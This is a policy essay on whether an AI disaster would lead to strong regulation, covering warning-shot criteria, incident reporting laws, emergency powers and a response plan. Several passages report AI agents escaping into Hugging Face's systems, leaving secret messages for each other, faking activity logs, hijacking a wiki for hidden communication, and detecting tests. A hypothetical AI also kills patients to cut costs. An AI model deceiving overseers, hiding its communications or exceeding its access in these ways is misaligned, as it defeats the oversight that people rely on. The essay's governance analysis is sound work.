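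The people who can act also have to be afraid. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that various officials in Washington share the book's concern that superintelligence would kill everyone, but that they lack power. Krueger has better evidence, since he points to how quickly concern about AI grew in 2026. He partly credits events that killed nobody, such as the July escape into Hugging Face's systems and the AI employees' statement on pacing development.

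### Whether a suitable event will come in time

People who worried about AI early on often assumed that catastrophe would come without a useful warning. *preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers that assumption weaker now, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven. A system that is very good at hacking but bad at hiding may get caught before it does great damage.

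A group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier development has listed what an event needs if it is to work as a warning shot:

- It has to be likely, and to happen while governments can still prevent something worse.
- It has to make a strong impression, unfold quickly, and surprise people enough that they reconsider what they believe.
- People have to blame AI for it, whether or not AI was really responsible.
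- It has to turn people against further AI development.
- A workable policy has to be ready, with advocates in a position to promote it.

The researchers conclude that there may well never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Their list overlaps with Birkland's definition of a focusing event, especially on suddenness. But Birkland was describing what puts an issue on the agenda, while blame and hostility to AI affect what officials do after that.

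Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that a suitable event may never come. Safeguards could stop amateurs from misusing AI but fail against a skilled, well-funded group. The small harms that might have served as warnings would then never happen, and the first serious one could be enormous. He also expects near misses to get little national coverage, and job losses to build up too slowly to make headlines.

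He was too pessimistic about near misses. Senators cited some from 2026 when they pressed for a vote, though no law followed. His point about safeguards is harder to check, because outsiders would see the same thing whether safeguards stopped every amateur or amateurs were never a danger.

People can also get used to warnings. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, says that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems had done both in tests by August 2025, and the public reaction was slight. It also argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not reveal itself with a clumsy attempt. Any warning would therefore come from a much weaker system, and its developer could say that the next version fixes the fault.

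### Tracing the harm to AI

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that manages intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation. Some who accept the finding argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all.

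Elmore concludes that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She had thought for years about whether machines could learn language, and within months of seeing it hold a conversation she had left her job to campaign for a pause. Millions of other people saw it too and carried on as before. She therefore wants campaigners to explain the danger now, which they would also do if they expected no warning at all.

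Past disasters suggest that Elmore overstates how much the public needs to know. In 1937, people could understand that a medicine had poisoned children without a theory of drug regulation, and a few specialists with a bill were enough to get a law passed. But the cause of those deaths was clear within days. Elmore's advice matters most when the cause is disputed, as it probably would be after many AI accidents.

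Disputes may also last longer than they used to. Another forum post, *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, argues that political groups now get such different information from their social media feeds that they may not recognise the same warning. COVID-19 gives this some support, as Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weak international response partly on low public trust, politicised expertise and the dispute over the virus's origin.

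### Whether the response restrains AI

The government placed no new limits on AI in response to the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026, although nobody doubted that AI had found them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week in which Bitcoin fell sharply, cybersecurity shares rose sharply, and a US official told people they didn't have to hoard food. Eight technology companies backed the National Security Agency's call for faster upgrades. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of cooperation with the companies and of "ensuring America's leadership" in the technology.

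Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also argued against restricting such research by American AI companies, on the grounds that laboratories in other countries could do it too. Replacing weak encryption is sensible, and nobody had been harmed. But officials treated the discovery as a problem with encryption, and companies could make the same argument about foreign competitors after a worse event.

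Leicht worries that the first big shock will produce the wrong law. He compares such a law to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built to stop an infantry assault like those of the First World War. The German army went around them in 1940. If the first AI shock is a deepfake that crashes the stock market, legislators may regulate video platforms. Unions and employers may dominate the debate if it is a wave of layoffs. By the time a more relevant event occurs, politicians will have taken positions that are hard to change.

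He probably goes too far in suggesting that there is only one chance, since Congress failed to pass a gun law after Sandy Hook but passed one after Uvalde.

If Anyone Builds It gives two examples of government responses that did not match the event. After terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States also overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. After COVID-19, governments did not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. The site describes Iraq as a reason for some hope, since officials already worried about superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to ban it. But officials who already wanted to speed up AI development could use the same disaster to do so.

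Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its nature is undeniable and it harms all the major powers equally. It also helps if people trust the experts in the relevant field and institutions for coordination already exist there. The financial crisis met these conditions, unlike COVID-19.

### A pandemic and an attack on infrastructure

The table applies the researchers' list to two events that people often propose as warning shots. It summarises their reasoning but omits whether a policy is ready, because that depends more on advocates than on the event.

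| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Likely, since similar attacks have happened without AI |
| In time | Doubtful, as governments could be overwhelmed while AI development continued | Probably |
| Strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Uncertain, if attacks get worse gradually |
| Surprising | Yes | Doubtful, after years of warnings |
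| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |

If AI helped cause a pandemic, people might never find out. Scientists still don't know for certain where COVID-19 or the 1918 flu began, and an engineered virus might carry no sign that its maker had used a chatbot. The chatbot developer's records could show it, if the developer had kept them and was willing to hand them over, but a careful attacker could split the work between several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. Hospitals and vaccine makers would also be using AI to fight the disease, which would give companies a good argument for building more AI.

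The attention an attack on infrastructure gets seems to depend more on its effect on daily life than on the technical damage. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and the resulting queues for petrol led the White House to get involved.

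The researchers and Leicht disagree about whether people would blame AI for such an attack. Leicht expects it to look like the work of unusually good human hackers until long after people have stopped paying attention. The researchers think AI agents leave clearer traces, and cite a breach of Mexican government agencies in which code changed faster than a person could have written it. Recent cases support both views. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model to carry out most of a hacking campaign. But when the researchers wrote about a July 2026 attack on water utilities in Minnesota, nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved.

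Even a cyberattack clearly linked to AI might lead only to better defences. After attackers used its model in the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the same abilities that helped them also made the model crucial for defence. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, but little international governance followed. If a hostile government carried out an attack during a wider conflict, the public would probably blame that government and might want more powerful AI to respond.

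### Multiplying the chances

The following probabilities are invented. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a serious AI event happens early enough to matter, a 40 percent chance that people trace it to AI while they are still paying attention, a 30 percent chance that legislators want to restrain AI in response, and a 50 percent chance that a workable bill is ready. If these are independent, the chance that waiting leads to a strong law is

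0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3 percent, although none of the four steps looks hopeless.

The steps are not really independent, because advocates who draft a bill usually also explain the danger to officials and reporters. A country with a bill ready is therefore more likely to recognise AI's role in a disaster and to want restraint. Suppose a country is equally likely to be prepared or unprepared for an AI disaster, and the chance of a timely event is 50 percent in both cases.

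| | Prepared | Unprepared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trace the event to AI | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Legislators want restraint | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| A bill is ready | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a strong law | 13.5% | 0.1% | 6.8% |

The average for each step is unchanged, but the overall chance of a strong law has more than doubled, and nearly all of that chance comes from the prepared country. An unprepared country that waits for a disaster passes a strong law one time in a thousand.

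The steps can also work against each other. A disaster so large that nobody could deny AI's role might leave a government too overwhelmed to legislate. Several smaller events, though, would give several chances to pass a law. With the original numbers, each timely event has a 6 percent chance of leading to a strong law (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5), and the chance that at least one of five independent events does so is 27 percent. Leicht would expect the later events to have less effect.

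Almost any outcome looks unlikely when you multiply the probabilities of several doubtful steps. That includes passing a strong law without a disaster, which also requires a majority, an agreed text and a president willing to sign it. The calculation is a reason not to rely on a disaster, but it doesn't show that passing a strong law without one is easy.

### The case against legislating early

Legislating now could be a mistake, even if waiting for a disaster is a poor plan. Leicht points out that without evidence of actual harm, it is hard to judge how strict a law should be. For example, if Congress had passed a genetic engineering bill in 1977 creating the national licensing commission that Senator Kennedy wanted, the commission might have kept restricting laboratories long after scientists had concluded that most of the work was safe.

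Rules can also become outdated. Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, warned that laws are often out of date "by the time [they] go through the system" (Fortune, 2023). The training threshold in the California and New York laws may be an early example, since a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below it and escape the rules.

A strict law could also hold back useful technology. A ban on models as good at hacking as Mythos would have kept Mythos from attackers, but also from the organisations that used it to repair their own systems. At the event where Younger spoke, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called a proposed six-month pause in AI development "foolish" and said development should go faster.

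Some people add that lessons from accidents improve safety rules, as they have in aviation. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that this works only when engineers can find out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the misbehaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what caused it. A society also couldn't learn in time from an accident it couldn't recover from.

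These objections are much stronger against some laws than others. A duty to report incidents does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and it gives legislators evidence they lack. Requiring a licence for every new model would do far more harm if legislators had overestimated the danger. Legislators can let an agency update a technical threshold, which deals with part of Younger's concern. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a better-informed law, because a legislature under pressure may act before investigators have finished, as Congress did after September 11.

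### Hoping for harm

Elmore says she will never hope for a disaster, because her work is to prevent one, and she calls it callous to look for the benefits of failing. Few people openly defend such hopes. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable, and the executive Russell describes was comparing one disaster with a worse one. Someone can think a small accident would be better than extinction without wanting either.

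Hoping for a disaster does more harm when it affects what people do. A campaigner who expects to gain from an accident has less reason to report a fault that could cause one. In the example above, a disaster that arrived in time would lead to a strong law only about 6 to 14 percent of the time, so if someone let it happen for the sake of the law, people would usually die and no strong law would pass. The victims would not have agreed to take that chance. Krueger imagines having to tell the public that experts knew of the danger but thought people too stupid to understand it until some of them had died.

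The executive's position differs from a campaigner's because his own company might cause the disaster. Russell thinks the heads of AI companies can't stop alone because their investors would fire them. In Gardels, he says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they want to stop if everyone else does. An executive who believes this can ask legislators now for a law that binds all the companies.

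## What to prepare before a policy window opens

Planning for a disaster does not require hoping for one. In the invented example above, nearly all of the chance of a strong law came from the country that had prepared. Most of the same preparation would also help to pass a law in a year without a disaster.

### Crisis laws and the drafts behind them

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post for AI safety advocates, gabsherm writes that after a crisis, Congress tends to use text that somebody has already written. The post's three American examples hold up in part.

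In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress had set up to improve the country's cyber defences, published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents. Nine months later, Americans learned that Russian spies had entered federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies in sectors such as energy and health to report a major attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24.

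Congress put about 25 of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations into the annual defence bill, which it passed two days before the SolarWinds breach became public, so the breach doesn't explain their adoption. Four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress and could get text into bills themselves. The law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks took another 15 months, during which the Colonial Pipeline attack gave its supporters a second example. The agency responsible then missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules.

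gabsherm's account of the 2008 bank bailout, in which the Treasury had a three-page proposal ready months before the crash, seems to merge two documents. In April 2008 two Treasury officials wrote a memo of about ten pages, nicknamed "Break the Glass", on how the government might rescue the banks. The three-page text was a draft bill that the Treasury sent to Congress in September, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. The House voted down an expanded version, and Congress passed a much longer one on October 3 with oversight bodies and limits on executive pay. The early memo helped officials move fast, but legislators still rewrote the terms.

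President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of its surveillance powers had been proposed before the attacks. In 2000, for example, the Clinton administration proposed extending orders for tracing telephone calls to internet traffic.

As gabsherm acknowledges, the text in all three cases came from people inside government or close to it, which is discouraging for a campaign group with a good draft but no allies in Congress. The cases show that a draft can shape what a law contains, but they can't show that having a draft makes a law more likely, because a law passed in all three.

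### What to have ready

In early 2026 an AI policy strategist wrote a memo telling colleagues to expect a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in the world, as COVID-19 did that winter. Many of them assumed that a crisis would make good policies possible, but when the strategist asked what they would do, they talked about flying to Washington and calling everyone they knew. The memo advises each organisation to pick the one to three crises it thinks most likely, list specific tasks for each, and update the lists twice a year. The lists also expose gaps in preparation, because a task such as "call the committee's staff director" is useless if nobody has met that person.

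The strategist published the memo after OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and reported that some people had found planning inspired by it very helpful in responding to the escape. This evidence is second-hand, comes from unnamed people, and concerns a fairly small event. But the exercise takes only a few days, so limited evidence is enough to justify it.

Supporters should draft bills at several strengths, because nobody knows in advance how strong a law an event will make possible. A weak version might require developers to report incidents and preserve records. A middle version could add outside testing and a power to halt a model, and a strong version could also require a licence for each release. Congress already has most of this material in the bills of December 2026, but it hasn't agreed on which parts to keep if only half of them can get 60 votes in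 the Senate. Supporters can settle that among themselves beforehand, whereas the negotiators after the Uvalde shooting had to do it in a month.

Each version needs a sponsor from each party, preferably on the committee that would handle it, and a replacement in case one loses an election. It also needs staff who already know the text. gabsherm points out that members of Congress tend to take advice from people they trust, often their own staff, before they listen to outside experts. The blog recommends writing proposals short enough to serve as a starting point for negotiation, and showing them to staff well before they need them.

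International agreements take longer to draft, so an early start matters more. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 agreement on refrigerant gases, which had an American-led draft years before governments were willing to adopt it. They recommend that governments settle the scope, main duties and wording of an AI treaty now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until they are ready to sign. The draft should have separable parts, so that diplomats can use the part on biological weapons after a biological incident without reopening the rest. It should also assign enforcement to existing bodies where possible.

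Drafting a treaty that postpones enforcement may be easier than settling the postponed parts later. The annex to the WHO's pandemic agreement, for example, is still unfinished. But governments can agree on smaller measures without a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest emergency contacts between governments, like the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and teams of technical experts from allied countries' AI institutes that could travel to an incident.

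### How an event becomes known

The public learned of the July escape because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that the agent was its own. A smaller victim might never have found out. Under Birkland's definition, an event is a focusing event only if officials and the public learn of it. For an accident inside an AI company, a legal duty to report may be the only way to ensure that they do.

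California's S.B. 53 was the only US state frontier law in force at the time. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if it threatens imminent harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the escape arguably did not count. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind could apply, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The FRONTIER Act also lists this kind of incident.

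The law requires that the deception happen outside a test designed to produce it. The escape arguably meets this requirement, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had hidden anything. Later evidence makes deception look more likely. Mission Local reported that an investigation by the evaluation group METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the break-in did limited damage, far less serious than mass casualties.

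Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the incident fell below the threshold. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, S.B. 1047, would have covered it. He is probably right, because the bill's list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. However, the developer would have had to report such an incident only if it increased the risk of critical harm.

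The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the July escape reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the office. The escape came days before the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, as Tech Policy Press noted, so the office could not yet have fined a company for failing to report.

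| | California's S.B. 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Did the July escape have to be reported? | No, according to state officials | Yes, according to Herbosch |
| What OpenAI did | Published an account voluntarily | Notified the AI Office |
| Required contents of a report | Little more than a date and a short summary | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required |

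Other cases suggest that the European duty is also uncertain in practice. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI did file a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still said that companies decide how, when and what to report.

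Arnold and Llerena object that S.B. 53 makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer and whether the risk has risen. A regulator often can't tell either until it has the details a report would provide. They would require companies to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the full account once it has dealt with the problem. The federal FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach because its categories for stolen model weights and loss of control don't require injury.

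The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California's does, so they have the same gap.

Regulators learn what happened from a confidential report, but voters and most legislators don't, so the report can't move the issue up the agenda. Publishing every report immediately would make companies less candid and might give attackers ideas. A reasonable compromise is to keep the first notice confidential and require a public summary within a fixed time, such as 60 days.

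### Agreeing on whether AI was the cause

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes several measures that would make it easier to trace harm to an AI system. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and victims would have a more reliable way to identify whose agent had entered their systems. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents and near misses, including those during training and internal use. GovAI also wants to test legal protection for companies that report early.

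Aviation is a model for the last two ideas. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't write the rules, so it has no regulations of its own to defend, and people suing an airline can't use its reports as evidence. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI investigator would need similar independence, protected by law. The US had a Cyber Safety Review Board that examined major hacks, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese breach of American telephone companies.

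International findings carry more weight if several governments announce them together. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and exercises in which decision-makers practise explaining a crisis to the public. They accept that no finding will convince everyone. But investigators who agree beforehand on what evidence would count, such as matching logs from the developer and the victim, are harder to accuse of choosing a standard to suit their conclusion.

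### Powers for an emergency

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that the British government could not intervene properly in an AI emergency. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the centre's proposals for a UK AI bill. Under these proposals, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to a model during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials and companies would regularly rehearse their response.

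Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's report, told TIME that without new powers the government might find itself "scrambling to find levers" when it needed to act within hours. He presents the plan as an alternative to regulating models directly. Britain would accept that companies will release more dangerous models than it would like, and prepare for the consequences. That makes the plan easier to adopt for a government that fears losing access to American models, but it does little to prevent the emergency.

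Britain already has a very broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make almost any rule that Parliament could, for up to 30 days at a time, if existing law is inadequate. Its breadth suggests that the main gap is practical. Even with full legal authority, an official has to know whom to call at an American company at night, and the company has to be able to cut off one model without shutting down the hospitals that use it. Rehearsals would help more with this than another statute, though a specific power would remove arguments about whether the general one applied.

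The "kill switch" amendment that MPs debated in June would have provided part of such a power. But the bill it was attached to may not take full effect until 2029, according to Pinsent Masons, so attaching emergency powers to a slow-moving law can delay them.

The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold. China is further along, at least in its published guidance. Its national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

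### How preparation can go wrong

A government without a plan may use whatever powers are most readily available. In June 2026 the White House invited developers to submit models voluntarily. Less than two weeks later it restricted access to Mythos and held back an OpenAI model, and by the end of the month it had lifted both restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, see this as overreach by officials with few other options. They fear that in a worse crisis, intelligence agencies will take over by default and test models in secret, leaving others little chance to challenge the results.

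Prepared powers can also be too broad. Within two weeks of getting $700 billion to buy mortgage assets, the Treasury was using it to buy shares in banks, and by the end of the year it was lending to carmakers. Many economists thought buying shares was a better use of the money. But the case shows how far officials can take a power from its stated purpose. An official who could shut down any AI system in an "emergency" might be tempted to shut down one belonging to a political opponent.

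Another danger is writing rules that address only the last event. After a man tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001, American airports eventually made nearly all passengers take off their shoes, a practice that lasted until 2025. A law written in response to the July escape might regulate the isolated environments where companies test models' hacking skills, but do nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological virus. It might also restrict public releases, though the escape involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Leicht and Phillips-Robins name biological weapons and openly published models as likely sources of the next shock. Both are harder to handle at short notice, because vaccines take time to develop and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

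Industry will have drafts ready too. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, and a company that has just had an accident knows things legislators don't, but it also has good reason to propose duties it already meets. By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, so legislators who need text in a hurry are more likely to have a company's draft than a campaigner's. Legislators could protect themselves by having their own staff or an independent institute compare the drafts before any crisis.

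### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress attached one to 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act, which were to lapse at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. One of the other two let investigators demand business records, and the government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed that section several times before Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013. The next expiry date, in 2015, gave opponents the leverage to end the bulk collection, but only because legislators and the public now knew how the government was using the section.

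Expiry dates can also end laws that people still want. The US ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. If a frontier AI law needed renewal every three years, and each vote had a 70 percent chance of success, the law would have a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of surviving three renewals. Companies could wait for it to expire. An expiry date therefore suits emergency powers better than a duty to report incidents, because emergency powers do the most damage if they outlast the emergency.

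Mandatory review is milder, because the law continues unless somebody acts. California's S.B. 53 has state agencies help keep its requirements current as the technology changes, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But reviews can miss the powers that matter. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary powers should continue. In September 2020 MPs renewed them by 330 votes to 24. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns under a 1984 law, so the vote did not cover the rules that most affected people's lives.

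Legislators can also write a duty that begins only when models reach a certain ability. This would answer part of the case against legislating early, since a strict rule would burden no one if models never reached that ability. The EU's AI Act already works a little like this, placing extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. But it usually judges capability by the computing power used in training, which developers can reduce by training more efficiently.

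Measuring the ability itself is more accurate in principle, but tests are noisy. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that completes at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that can really complete 55 percent of such tasks would score below half on a 100-task test about 13 percent of the time, and escape the licence requirement. With 1,000 tasks, that would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time. Developers may also put little effort into getting a high score, and some models can tell when they are being tested. So the regulator should choose the tasks, keep them secret, and either run the test or have it run by someone the developer doesn't pay.

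Somebody must also be willing to announce that a model has crossed the threshold. In January 2020 the WHO's emergency committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and a week passed before the organisation declared one. A numerical trigger that takes effect automatically avoids that delay, but it will sometimes be wrong. Occasional errors seem acceptable for a temporary measure, such as a 30-day pause on release while experts check the result.

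### A plan for the first three months

Suppose ambulance dispatch systems fail in three American states, and eleven people die before engineers restore service. By evening, one dispatch company says its logs recorded an AI agent switching off the backup servers. The plan below assumes Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, so some steps depend on cooperation or existing powers.

On the first day, the priority is to stop any ongoing harm and save the evidence. The government's AI testing centre calls the developers whose models might be involved and asks them to suspend the agent's access and preserve its logs, instructions and model version. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so the agency could coordinate containment. Without such a law, officials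 need phone numbers and a written understanding with each company.

Advocates send legislators' staff a single page that lists what is known, what isn't, and who is qualified to comment. They don't blame AI for the deaths, because officials would trust them less next time if the cause turned out to be a faulty update.

During the first week, independent investigators compare the developer's records with the dispatch company's and publish a preliminary finding with their level of confidence. If foreign systems were also affected, allied institutes join the announcement. Sponsors choose which version of their bill to introduce by checking whether each clause would have made this failure less likely or less deadly, and whether it would still be useful if the next accident involved a virus instead of a server. They move any clause that fails both tests to a separate bill. The committee chair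 sets a hearing date and invites the victims' families, the developer and the investigators.

If the investigators find that AI was not involved, the sponsors say so publicly and stop using the deaths as an argument. They can set the bill aside for later.

If the finding holds, the next three weeks matter most, because news coverage of a disaster usually drops quickly in that time. The committee holds its hearing in the second or third week and votes on the bill by the sixth. Sponsors negotiate from the list of priorities they agreed on before the accident, and give up the licence before incident reporting or the power to halt a model. Any emergency power in the bill expires after a year unless Congress renews it, but the reporting duty has no expiry date. Diplomats also circulate the draft treaty's section on attacks on emergency services during this period.

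By the end of the third month, the investigators publish their full report and the sponsors correct the bill wherever it conflicts with the findings. If leaders still haven't scheduled a vote on the bill, the sponsors try to attach it to the annual defence bill, as supporters of the Solarium Commission's proposals did. They also record which senators objected to which clauses, because those notes will save weeks if another window opens.
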